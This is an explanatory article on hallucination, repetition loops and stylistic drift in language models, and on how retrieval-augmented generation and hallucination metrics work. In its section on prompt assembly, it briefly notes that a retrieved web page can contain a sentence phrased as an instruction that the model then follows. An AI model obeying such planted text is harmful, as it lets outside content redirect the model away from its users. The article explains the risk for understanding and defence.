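# Hallucination, repetition and stylistic drift in language models, and whether retrieval grounding fixes them

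## Three different failures and the remedy proposed for them

Large language models usually write so fluently that their failures are easy to miss. A model may state something false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucination. It may repeat the same words until it reaches its length limit. Its style may also drift, for example from formal to chatty, although nobody asked for a change. Developers often propose retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as a remedy for all three. In RAG, software fetches documents relevant to the request and adds them to the model's input. Researchers have tested RAG heavily against hallucination, less often and with mixed results against repetition, and very little against drift.

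### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, uses the common approximation that a token is worth about three quarters of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and this set of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, each conditional on everything before it:

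P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Decoding is the procedure that picks a token from the model's distribution over next tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose a model has reached "The bridge crosses the" and gives "river" a probability of 0.5, "bay" 0.3 and "road" 0.2. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it always writes "river". Beam search also aims for high probability, but it keeps several candidate continuations and compares the probability of each as a whole. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it writes "road" one time in five.

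Two settings control how random sampling is. The first, temperature (t), rescales the model's raw score u for each token, so that the token's probability becomes exp(u/t) divided by the sum of these exponentials over the whole vocabulary. At t = 1 nothing changes. At t = 0.5 "river" rises to about 0.66 and "road" falls to about 0.11, and as t approaches zero sampling turns into greedy decoding. The second setting, p, is used in nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8, "road" drops out. The purpose is to cut off the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often enough to derail a text.

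The model can condition only on what fits in its context window, the limited number of tokens it can process at once. Instructions, earlier turns of a conversation, any documents and the output so far all share the window. A chat system has no running memory outside it. Natangelo (2025) explains in *The Narrative Continuity Test* that the system sends the entire conversation to the model again at every turn. When the conversation outgrows the window, the earliest tokens are dropped, however important they are.

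Everything else the model can state comes from its weights, the numbers set during training. This is called parametric knowledge, and answering from it alone, without retrieval or search, is called closed-book answering. Parametric knowledge can be quite specific. For example, the 2019-era model BART could complete the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises* when given only "The Sun". But it doesn't include events after the training data was collected or documents that were never in that data, such as a company's internal records.

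### Hallucination, and two ways of checking for it

A museum might ask a model for a formal guide to a stone bridge that opened in 1879, and the model might write, "The engineer Thomas Pell completed the bridge in 1902." The date is wrong, and the engineer never existed. This is a hallucination, which is fluent content that is false or unsupported by anything the model was given.

The "or" in that definition joins two different errors. A claim is factual if it is true of the world, and faithful if the passages given to the model support it, whether or not they are true. If a museum's leaflet misprints 1879 as 1897, a guide that gives 1897 is faithful but wrong, while one that gives 1879 from parametric knowledge is correct but unfaithful. A score that counts only factual errors will rank the second guide higher, and one that counts only faithfulness errors will rank the first higher.

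*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Summarisation researchers then used it for claims that the source document did not support. As models became general-purpose, it widened again to cover almost anything fluent and factually wrong. The paper illustrates the resulting ambiguity with a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might well call that a hallucination, while someone who works on general question answering might not. The paper proposes that each evaluation specify what it takes as the truth and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

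*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) did much to establish the distinction between faithfulness and factuality. Trained annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and marked every span that the article did not support. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the article, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. More than 70% of the summaries contained at least one hallucination. Some unsupported additions were true. For example, one system correctly added "2016" to a story about the London mayoral election, although the year appeared nowhere in the article. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The systems are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the distinction is still used.

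Some later papers define faithfulness more broadly. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also counts it as a faithfulness error when a model answers a question that the user wanted translated, or contradicts itself in the middle of a calculation. Both are real errors, but the narrower definition is more useful for judging retrieval because it covers only how the model used the retrieved passages.

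A model can also avoid hallucinating by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. The annotators for *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, label a cautious answer as no hallucination. That seems right, but a system could then get a perfect hallucination score by refusing every question, so a low hallucination rate means little unless we also know how often the system answered.

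### Repetition

A repetition loop is output in which the same words, sentences or reasoning steps recur and the model does not move on. In the museum example, the guide might repeat "The bridge has seven arches of pale stone" until it reaches the length limit. A fact-checker would have nothing to correct, because every sentence is true. Purposeful repetition, such as a contract's defined terms or a song's chorus, does not count as a loop.

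The best-known examples of repetition come from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Holtzman and colleagues gave it the start of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and decoded with beam search. The continuation repeated the name "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México" until it contained little else. This failure was common with decoding methods that seek high-probability text. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites a 2020 figure that 73.66% of greedy continuations ended in repetition.

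Many later chat models rarely loop, but the problem came back with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest, and all of them looped at low temperature. Under greedy decoding, one small model looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model whose output it was trained on looped in 4%. Loops can also be less obvious than the bridge example. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a "soft loop" in which a model keeps adding numbered entries to a list, but the entries begin to repeat the same answer.

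### Stylistic drift

Stylistic drift is an unrequested change in tone, formality, vocabulary or persona as a text or conversation gets longer. The third guide begins, "The bridge dates from 1879 and retains its original parapet." Five pages later it reads, "And just wait till you see the view, you'll love it!" The register, meaning the level of formality and manner of speaking that suit a setting, has changed, although the facts are correct and nothing repeats.

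The livelier ending counts as drift only because it was unrequested. If the curator had written halfway through that the guide was too stiff, the model would have been following an instruction. Natangelo's criterion for stylistic stability allows for this, since it requires the register to hold across turns and sessions unless the context or an explicit request calls for a shift. Not all researchers limit "drift" to unrequested changes. *ConvoDrift* (2026), a dataset of conversations, applies the word to planned, turn-by-turn changes of tone. In *Drift No More?* (2025), the model starts with instructions to keep a formal academic tone, and then the user asks for something "slightly more conversational", then for a personal anecdote. A model that becomes less formal in that test has broken its first instruction by following a later one, rather than changing its style unprompted.

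Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, set up a cleaner test. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write the user's side of 100 conversations of 100 turns each. They then replayed the same lines to three models under standing instructions to be cold, under standing instructions to be sarcastic, and with no style instruction. Because the user's words are the same in every condition, a cold assistant that warms up over the 100 turns is not responding to a new request. Reani and colleagues look in particular for a return to the model's default polite and emotionally supportive manner.

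### Retrieval-augmented generation

Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They defined knowledge-intensive tasks as those people could not reasonably perform without an external source of knowledge, such as answering trivia questions or checking a claim against an encyclopedia. They did not set out to fix repetition or stylistic drift. Their system worked in four steps, and most later systems follow the same outline.

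1. **Index.** They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into chunks of 100 words, 21 million in all, and stored a numerical representation of each.
2. **Search.** For every question, a retriever found the chunks whose representations best matched it, usually five or ten. A chunk that retrieval returns is a passage.
3. **Insert.** The system joined each passage to the question.
4. **Write.** BART, with 400 million parameters, generated the answer from the combined text.

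Lewis and colleagues trained the search and writing components together. Many developers now skip this joint training and instead place the retrieved passages in an already trained model's context window, ahead of the request.

RAG's results on facts were strong for their time. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions, the best closed-book system in the comparison, with 11 billion parameters, matched the reference answer 36.6% of the time. RAG reached 44.5% with a much smaller generator. In a separate task, the systems wrote clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Human evaluators compared 452 pairs of clues and judged RAG's more factual in 42.7% of pairs and plain BART's in 7.1%.

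A further experiment shows that the system's answers depend on the documents in its index. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between two editions of Wikipedia and asked the system who held them, swapping the edition in the index without retraining the system. With the 2016 edition it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 edition it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2016 edition it named only 4% of the 2018 leaders.

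However, the system still draws on its parametric knowledge. On Natural Questions, it answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of its passages contained the answer. This is useful in a quiz but risky where every claim should rest on a document. Grounding means basing what is written on identified source text, and retrieval makes this possible but does not guarantee it.

### What the documents are supposed to do

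RAG is meant to reduce hallucination by giving the model documents that contain the facts it lacks. *Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency* (2025) describes retrieved text as something the model can "copy or paraphrase instead of guessing" during decoding. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), this works as long as the search can find a correct reference. *SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval systems, cites legal research tools that used retrieval and still hallucinated at rates of up to 33%.

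One hypothesis is that retrieval reduces repetition because human-written text breaks the loop. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, suggest that a model degenerates less "by referencing retrieved human text". This is plausible because people's word choices are less predictable than the output of greedy decoding, and a fresh passage gives the model something to continue from besides its own last sentence. Whether the passage is correct would hardly matter. However, the model might stop repeating itself only to reproduce long stretches of the passage, a fault known as context copying.

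For style, the hypothesis is that source text keeps the writing consistent because the model always has a sample of the right voice in view, however long the exchange grows. *AI YOU Town* (2026) describes a system based on this idea, which stores notes on a persona's speaking style and values and periodically refreshes them so that the model always writes from a current copy. An ordinary retriever, by contrast, selects passages for their subject, whatever their style. In *TA-RAG*, Kang and McCosker (2026) argue that the style of these passages can override a request for a particular tone. Their example is a peer-support service for people with HIV. Clinical guidelines use the phrase "HIV patient", but the community prefers "person living with HIV", and a model that writes from the guidelines may reproduce the clinical term. Its answer would be factual and faithful to the source but in the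 wrong register. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens, but it gives a reason to expect that retrieval could make style worse.

The claims that retrieval fixes hallucination, repetition and stylistic drift are separate causal claims. The first is about the information in a retrieved passage, the second about the passage's effect on word probabilities, and the third about its voice. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, even when it comes from the same experiment. Wang and colleagues trained models with and without retrieval on the same data, with the same decoder design and number of training steps. Retrieval cut the share of outputs containing repetitive phrases by 21% on average across four model sizes, but factual accuracy improved only moderately and the variety of the outputs hardly changed. The comparison covered text quality, factuality and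 toxicity, but not whether a text kept the same register throughout.

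## How retrieved text enters a model's output

Retrieved text goes through several steps before it can affect the answer, and each step can lose the fact the user needs. Suppose a visitor types "Who designed the stone bridge?" into a museum's chat system. A page in the museum's archive describes the bridge and continues, "Edwin Marlow designed it, and it opened in 1879." The system handles that sentence in seven steps: splitting, embedding, search, reranking, assembling the prompt, writing and citing.

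The first four steps are unnecessary for a small archive. *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a 2024 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends putting the whole collection in the prompt if it is smaller than 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages; larger collections need a search.

### From an archive to a short list of passages

The simplest way to split documents into chunks is to cut after a fixed number of words, and Lewis and colleagues used 100. A cut can fall in the middle of the sentence about Marlow, but overlapping the chunks makes it more likely that one of them contains the whole sentence. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (2026) used chunks of 150 words with an overlap of 15. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) tested an overlap of half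 a chunk, which doubled the size of the index, and a search could then return two chunks from the same part of a document. Other methods cut at paragraph or sentence boundaries, or group sentences with similar meanings.

Splitting a document into chunks can separate a sentence from the context that explains it, even when the split falls between sentences. The Marlow sentence calls the bridge only "it", which is unclear when the sentence appears alone. Anthropic gives the example of a chunk from a financial filing that reports 3% revenue growth over the previous quarter but names neither the company nor the date. To fix this, Anthropic has a language model write 50 to 100 tokens of explanation for every chunk, and the software attaches the explanation to the chunk before indexing.

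Embedding turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Lewis and colleagues used one neural network to embed passages and another to embed questions. They scored each pair by the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. A question about who "designed" a bridge can therefore match a passage about its "engineer". Embeddings are less reliable for exact strings. A search of a support database for "Error code TS-999" may return passages about error codes in general. BM25, an older method that matches words, handles such queries better, so developers often run both and merge the rankings.

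The search takes the question's vector and returns the k chunks with the best scores. Checking every vector in a large index would take too long, so most systems search approximately. *The Survey of Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation in Large Language Models* (Huang and Huang, 2024) describes several ways to do this, including one that links similar vectors in a graph so that the search only has to compute distances in a small part of it. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) used approximate search to query a database of 2 trillion tokens in 10 milliseconds. However, an approximate search sometimes misses the best chunk. A search for the top k also returns k chunks even when none is relevant. If the museum had lost the page about Marlow, the model would still get k passages, perhaps about other bridges.

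A reranking model scores each candidate chunk together with the question and returns a shorter, reordered list. This is slower than comparing vectors but more accurate, and it is practical because the search has already reduced the number of candidates. Anthropic used reranking to cut 150 candidates to 20. Reranking can't recover a chunk that the search missed.

Anthropic measured how much relevant material was missing from the final 20 chunks a search selected, using collections that included code, fiction and scientific papers. Ordinary embeddings missed 5.7%. Adding an explanation to each chunk reduced this to 3.7%, then adding BM25 brought it to 2.9% and reranking to 1.9%. Anthropic was testing its own method, and the test covers only the search, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the passages it receives, which it may not.

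### From the passages to a cited answer

Assembly combines the passages with the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the question into one sequence of tokens. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) treats this as a separate step because a system needs rules for what to include, how to order it and how far to trust it. An outdated leaflet may be placed above its correction. A web page may contain a sentence phrased as an instruction, and the model may follow it because it processes instructions and passages in the same way. Anthropic got better results with 20 passages than with 5 or 10, but warns that too much text can distract a model.

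The model then writes the answer token by token, just as it would without retrieval. The passages affect the output through attention, the part of the network that gives each earlier token a weight and combines information from those tokens accordingly. After "The designer was", the name in the passage may get a large weight, which makes "Edwin" much more probable as the next token. But the network also uses what it learned in training, and if that favors another name, that name keeps some probability. *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) models the result as a fusion of two distributions, one from the model's knowledge and one from the retrieved texts. The fusion can supply missing knowledge or lead to a wrong answer. A developer can't directly set the balance between the two sources, and an instruction such as "answer only from the documents"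 affects it only as more text in the prompt.

A citation links a statement in the answer to a passage in a source document. With Anthropic's *Citations* feature, software splits the documents into sentences. The model writes its citations in a fixed format, and the software converts each one into a location and copies the cited text from the document. Anthropic guarantees that each citation points to a real passage. However, the feature doesn't guarantee that every extracted value has a citation, and the cited passage may not support the claim. The museum's system could name Thomas Pell, the invented engineer from the earlier example, and cite the real sentence about Marlow.

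### Models that search repeatedly

Early RAG systems usually searched once for each question. *ITER* (2026) traces repeated searching to systems such as WebGPT and ReAct, in which a model could examine the results of one search and then search again. This is now the common design in frontier products. According to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation, GPT-6.2 Astra can refine its searches as it reads the results, open a page, and search for text within it. A single fact typically takes one to three searches and a comparison can take ten or more, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation. Commercial "deep research" systems, as *SearchArt* (2026) describes them, also plan their searches and combine evidence from many sources.

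*SoK* describes the loop formally. At step t the system has a memory Mₜ, which starts with the user's question. The model selects an action aₜ from a probability distribution π(aₜ | Mₜ). The action may be a search with a new query, a reasoning step, a call to another tool, or STOP. After a search, the software adds the result oₜ to the memory:

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {oₜ}

The loop runs until the model selects STOP or reaches a fixed maximum number of steps. The model then writes its answer from everything in the memory.

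Searching more than once helps because later queries can use what earlier ones found. The first search might return a page that names Marlow as the designer of "the north crossing", and a second search for that phrase could confirm that it is the same bridge. A system that searches only once can't do this, because the phrase was not in the question. Mistakes can carry over in the same way, so if the first page wrongly credits Pell, the next query will probably be about Pell.

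The model may also answer without searching. Anthropic says that Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts. The designer of a nineteenth-century bridge could easily count as stable knowledge, so the visitor might get a closed-book answer even though the system has a search tool. Developers can make searching more likely through the system prompt, which contains their standing instructions to the model.

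Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, used GPT-5 as a judge to identify errors in the step-by-step records of two search agents. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, the most common error for both agents was an ineffective query, which the judge found in 47 of 100 runs with the model MiroThinker-30B and 41 of 100 with GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini also tended to stop too early. It did so in 75 of 100 runs on another benchmark, XBench-DS, but still answered 41% of the questions correctly, so some of its correct answers must have come from searches that the judge considered incomplete. These models are well behind the current frontier, and the rates may be lower now, but more capable models still have to choose queries and decide when to stop.

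### Retrieval inside the model

In all the systems described so far, the model receives the passages together as ordinary input text. Other designs add retrieval at different points, and its effect is easier to see in their formulas.

Lewis and colleagues did not put all the passages into one prompt. They joined each passage to the question separately, computed the probability of an answer with that passage in view, and added up the results. Each passage z had a weight P(z | x), which was larger the better it matched the question x. In the version they called RAG-Sequence, the probability of an answer y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on is

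P(y | x) ≈ Σ_z P(z | x) × Πᵢ P(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The product is the probability of writing the whole answer from one passage, and the sum runs over the retrieved passages. A second version, RAG-Token, takes the sum at every token instead:

P(y | x) ≈ Πᵢ Σ_z P(z | x) × P(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The order of multiplying and averaging probabilities matters when passages disagree. Suppose one passage says "Marlow, 1879", another says "Pell, 1902", and the two have equal weight. The model copies the name and the date from the passage it is given with probability 0.9 each, and otherwise uses the other passage's version. RAG-Sequence then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.41 and the spliced answer "Marlow, 1902" a probability of 0.09. RAG-Token gives both 0.25.

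Combining passages is useful when they complement each other. Lewis and colleagues found that RAG-Token did better at writing *Jeopardy!* clues, which often contain two separate facts. In a clue about Hemingway, one passage contributed most when the system began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and another when it began *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, no single passage dominated, apparently because the model could complete the titles from parametric knowledge. Retrieval may therefore determine one token, while the following ones depend largely on what the model learned in training.

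Borgeaud and colleagues built retrieval into the network itself with RETRO, a design that Wang and colleagues later tested for repetition. RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it searches a database for the chunks most similar to it. Each of these neighbours comes with the 64 tokens that followed it in its original document, so the model also gets an example of how a similar text continued.

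A separate network, the encoder, processes the neighbours. As the main network generates the next chunk, some of its layers attend to the encoder's output. This is cross-attention, meaning attention to a second text. For a token with internal representation h and encoded neighbours Y, it computes

CA(h, Y) = softmax(Y K Qᵀ h) Y V

K, Q and V are matrices learned in training. The softmax function turns how well h matches each token of the neighbours into weights that add up to 1, and the network updates h with the weighted combination.

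Because each search depends on the preceding chunk, RETRO generates its first chunk without retrieval. This is a problem for a short question like the one about the bridge, which would not fill a chunk. Wang and colleagues solved this by adding padding tokens to the left of short inputs. RETRO also searches for text that resembles what came before, and such text may not answer the question. Borgeaud and colleagues found that with retrieval switched off, RETRO predicted text only slightly worse than an ordinary model.

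### Mixing two distributions

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, left the network alone and changed only its final output. They ran a trained model over a collection of text and stored an entry for every token, made up of the token itself and a vector representing the text before it. A collection of Wikipedia articles produced 103 million entries. During generation, their system, kNN-LM, finds the stored vectors nearest to the vector for the current text. It then builds a second next-token distribution from the tokens stored with them:

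P_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σ exp(−d(kᵢ, f(x)))

Here f(x) is the vector for the current text x, kᵢ is a stored vector, and d is the squared distance between them. The sum covers the neighbours whose stored token is y, so closer neighbours count for more, and a token that none of the neighbours has gets zero. The system then mixes this distribution with the model's own, P_LM:

P′ = λP_kNN + (1 − λ)P_LM

The parameter λ sets the weight given to retrieval. Khandelwal and colleagues found that, for a model trained on Wikipedia, a λ of 0.25 worked best for predicting more Wikipedia text, and 0.65 worked best for predicting books with the help of stored text from books.

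Suppose the model has written "The designer was" and, for simplicity, that each surname is one token. The model gives "Marlow", the right name, a probability of 0.10 and "Pell" 0.30. The retrieved neighbours give "Marlow" 0.90 and "Pell" 0.05. With λ = 0.25, the mixture is

Marlow: 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30

Pell: 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.2375

Retrieval has made the right name more probable than "Pell" by a small margin, so greedy decoding now writes the right name. Sampling at temperature 1 would still write "Pell" almost one time in four. If λ were below about 0.19, "Pell" would remain more probable even with good retrieval.

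If the neighbours instead come from a page that repeats the false name, retrieval might give "Pell" 0.90 and "Marlow" 0.05. The mixture would then be 0.45 for "Pell" and 0.0875 for "Marlow". The formula now reinforces the error it corrected before, because it does not depend on whether the stored text is true.

The formula also does not rule anything out. If the neighbours gave "Pell" no probability at all, the mixture would still give it 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225. The other designs have no such fixed minimum, but in them too, retrieval shifts the probabilities without forcing the output to follow the source. In Lewis and colleagues' sum, each passage changes the probabilities that a language model computes, but that model can still give a high probability to a name from its training. RETRO's cross-attention updates a representation that later layers change further. Passages in a prompt act through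 attention alongside everything else the model has learned, and an agent that searches ten times still writes its answer this way.

The older extractive question-answering systems that Lewis and colleagues compared with theirs are limited to copying a span of text from a passage. An extractive system could have answered "Pell" only if the name was in a passage. It could still have copied the wrong name from the wrong page, and it could not have written the museum's guide.

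## How fabricated content is counted

Suppose a visitor asks the museum's chat system to describe the stone bridge, and the search returns two passages. One is the archive page, which gives Edwin Marlow as the designer and 1879 as the opening year. The other is a leaflet from the 1990s, according to which cars can cross the bridge. The city closed it to cars in 2015. The model's answer makes four claims:

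| Claim | True? | Supported by the passages? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1879 | Yes | Yes |
| It is open to cars | No | Yes, by the old leaflet |
| It has seven arches | Yes | No |
| Thomas Pell designed it | No | No |

Two of the four claims are true, so the answer's factuality score is 50%. The passages support two claims, so its faithfulness score is also 50%. The scores match by coincidence, since the claim about the cars is supported but false and the claim about the arches is true but unsupported. If an editor deletes every unsupported claim, the opening year and the cars remain, and the answer is 100% faithful but only 50% factual. If the editor deletes every false claim instead, the opening year and the arches remain, and the two scores are reversed.

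Under the definition in Alansari and Luqman's (2025) survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, the claim about the arches is an extrinsic hallucination even though it is true. So a hallucination rate means little unless we know what served as evidence and whether the rate is a share of claims, of answers, or only of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

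Researchers often score long answers much as in the museum example. Software splits the answer into claims, finds evidence for each, judges whether the evidence supports the claim, and then computes

score = supported claims / all claims

Three well-known methods follow these steps but use different evidence. FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, was designed for biographies and checks them against Wikipedia. Human annotators who applied it to biographies written by the ChatGPT of the time found support for 58% of the claims. SAFE, which Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, runs Google searches for each claim. RAGAS, a set of measures for retrieval systems that Es, James and colleagues proposed in 2023, includes a faithfulness score that checks claims only against the passages given to the model.

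FActScore and SAFE therefore estimate factuality, while RAGAS measures faithfulness. For the museum's answer, SAFE should return 50% if its searches find evidence of the arches and the 2015 closure. RAGAS should return 50% regardless of the actual state of the bridge. FActScore might return from 0 to 50%, depending on how much Wikipedia has about the bridge, because a true claim missing from Wikipedia counts as unsupported.

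The way a text is split into claims can change its score. The rule-based splitter in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) treated this sentence from a news summary as one claim: "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source article supported the prison term but not the arrest date. The paper's verifier, a language model, gave the claim a support probability of 0.00, so it scored zero out of one. A finer splitter would have produced two claims and a score of one out of two. A splitter can also raise a score by extracting trivial claims, such as "there is a bridge", which are almost always supported.

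The judging step usually relies on a language model too. Mulakkayala and colleagues showed their verifier the source and a claim, asked whether the source supported the claim, and computed

P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

from the probabilities of the two tokens. A claim passed at 0.50 or above. They warn that this number is not a calibrated probability, so a group of claims that each get 0.8 need not turn out to be supported 80% of the time.

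Incomplete evidence can also mislead a good judge. SAFE's judge works from search-result snippets, usually a sentence or two from each page. Suppose a local historian writes, "Guidebooks long named Thomas Pell as the engineer, but no such person existed." A snippet that ends at the comma appears to support the false claim about Pell. If a snippet omits the sentence confirming the seven arches, that true claim counts as unsupported. The judge in HalluHard, a newer benchmark, can open whole documents.

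Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with paid human annotators on about 16,000 claims, and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers then re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. The human labels therefore contained many errors, even though such labels often serve as the standard for automatic judges.

### Why short answers score well

The share of a model's claims that are supported measures precision, so it doesn't account for what the model left out. A supported one-sentence answer such as "The bridge opened in 1879" scores 100% by any of the three methods, and a model can raise its average by writing only the claims it is most likely to get right. Refusals contain no claims to score, and FActScore leaves them out of its average.

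Wei and colleagues addressed this with a measure called F1@K. K is the number of supported claims that a reader is assumed to want. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, then

precision = S / (S + N)

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the score is zero if S is zero. With K = 4, the museum's four-claim answer has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.5. The one-sentence answer has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.25, so it scores 0.4 and falls behind. With K = 2, both answers score 0.67. The ranking of a cautious model and a talkative one therefore depends on K, and the right K depends on the reader. A visitor who wants a tour may accept a few errors for more detail, while a lawyer probably won't.

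Mulakkayala and colleagues' experiment shows how much a system can reduce its measured rate of unsupported content by saying less. They took 916 answers that a detector had flagged as containing unsupported content and repaired them in several ways. One method deleted every claim that failed the verifier. Another used a model to rewrite the failed claims, with replacement by source text or deletion as a fallback. According to one of their three judge models, deletion reduced the share of answers with unsupported content by 39 percentage points and rewriting by 28. But deletion kept only 64% of the text, compared with 80% for rewriting. The researchers did not measure whether the shortened answers were still useful, so these results don't show that deletion was the better repair.

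### Marking the unsupported words by hand

Measuring an automatic judge's accuracy requires answers that people have already checked. The most widely used collection for retrieval systems is RAGTruth, which Niu, Wu and colleagues published in 2024. It contains nearly 18,000 responses from six language models, which answered questions from retrieved passages, summarised news articles, and turned structured records about businesses into prose. Annotators marked the exact words in each response that the source did not support. They also recorded whether each marked span contradicted the source or added something the source lacked, and whether the problem was evident or subtle.

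The annotations show that models given the source still produced unsupported content. In RAGTruth's test set of 2,700 responses, annotators marked at least one span in 943, or 35%. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 989 responses from each of two Llama models. Annotators had marked spans in 52% of the smaller model's responses and 40% of the larger one's. These models date from 2023, so the rates are poor evidence about current systems. RAGTruth is still useful for testing judges, although a judge that does well on it may do worse on the subtler errors of newer models.

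Researchers can also use span annotations to count the same errors by answer or by claim. In Mulakkayala and colleagues' experiment, annotators had marked at least one span in 740 of the 916 flagged answers (81%). The researchers could match 6,921 of the claims in these answers to their place in the text, and 1,206 of those claims (17%) overlapped a marked span. The percentage is higher for answers because a single bad claim is enough for an answer to count as hallucinated, and the average answer here had about eight or nine claims.

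Hu and colleagues' detector divides a response into fragments and counts the response as hallucinated only if the share of bad fragments exceeds a threshold, α. At α = 0, a single bad fragment is enough. A developer of a medical system might keep α at zero, while one whose users write fiction might raise it. The same responses can therefore have different hallucination rates, depending on α.

Mulakkayala and colleagues' verifier ranked claims fairly well. Given one claim that annotators had marked and one they had not, it rated the marked claim as less well supported about 88% of the time. Its yes-or-no decisions were much less accurate. It caught 86% of the marked claims, but annotators had marked only 40% of the claims it flagged. By its count, 37% of the claims were unsupported, compared with 17% by the annotators' count, which would give faithfulness scores of about 63% and 83%. Part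 of the gap may come from the approximate matching of claims to text, or from spans that the annotators missed.

The choice of judge also affects the results for whole answers. Before repairs, three judge models found unsupported content in 94%, 91% and 99% of the 916 answers, while annotators found it in 81%. After rewriting, the same judges found it in 65%, 71% and 98%. Based on the third judge alone, rewriting would appear to have achieved almost nothing. However, all three judges ranked the repair methods in the same order. Automatic judges therefore seem more trustworthy for comparing systems than for estimating how often a system hallucinates, and the comparison holds only if the same judge scored every system.

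### Tests with a document supplied

Vectara, which sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard that uses a simpler unit, the whole summary. Each model receives an article and an instruction to summarise it using only the information given, without inferring anything. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries counted as hallucinations, and it measures faithfulness to the article.

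Refusals don't count towards the rate, so Vectara publishes an answer rate alongside it. Its ranking of the 25 best models when the current leaderboard launched included only models that had summarised at least 95% of the articles.

That launch, in late 2025, replaced the old set of 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 new ones. By then the leading models had similar scores at the top of the old leaderboard. The new articles run to as many as 32,000 tokens, and about half are complex, such as a chip manual passage on how the state of certain pins determines the order of boot modes. Vectara found much higher hallucination rates than before. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. A much smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had the lowest rate, 3.3%.

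The models had not become worse. Vectara expected rates to rise because the new articles were longer and harder, and within the new set, rates were higher for longer and more complex articles. But Vectara had also revised the prompt, which may explain part of the increase. HHEM may also make more mistakes on long documents. A chart that joined the old rates to the new ones would falsely show a sudden increase in hallucination.

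Newer models have not brought the rates back down to very low levels. In Vectara's table from May 2026, reproduced by the blog CodingFleet, the rate was 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The capable models in these tables do not have the lowest rates, perhaps partly because the task requires summarising without inference, which favours models that stay close to the article's wording.

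Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, January 2025) also supplies documents of up to 32,000 tokens, but its requests are more varied and include question answering, summarising and rewriting. Three judge models from different developers assess each response, and the benchmark averages their scores to reduce the effect of a judge's bias towards its own model family.

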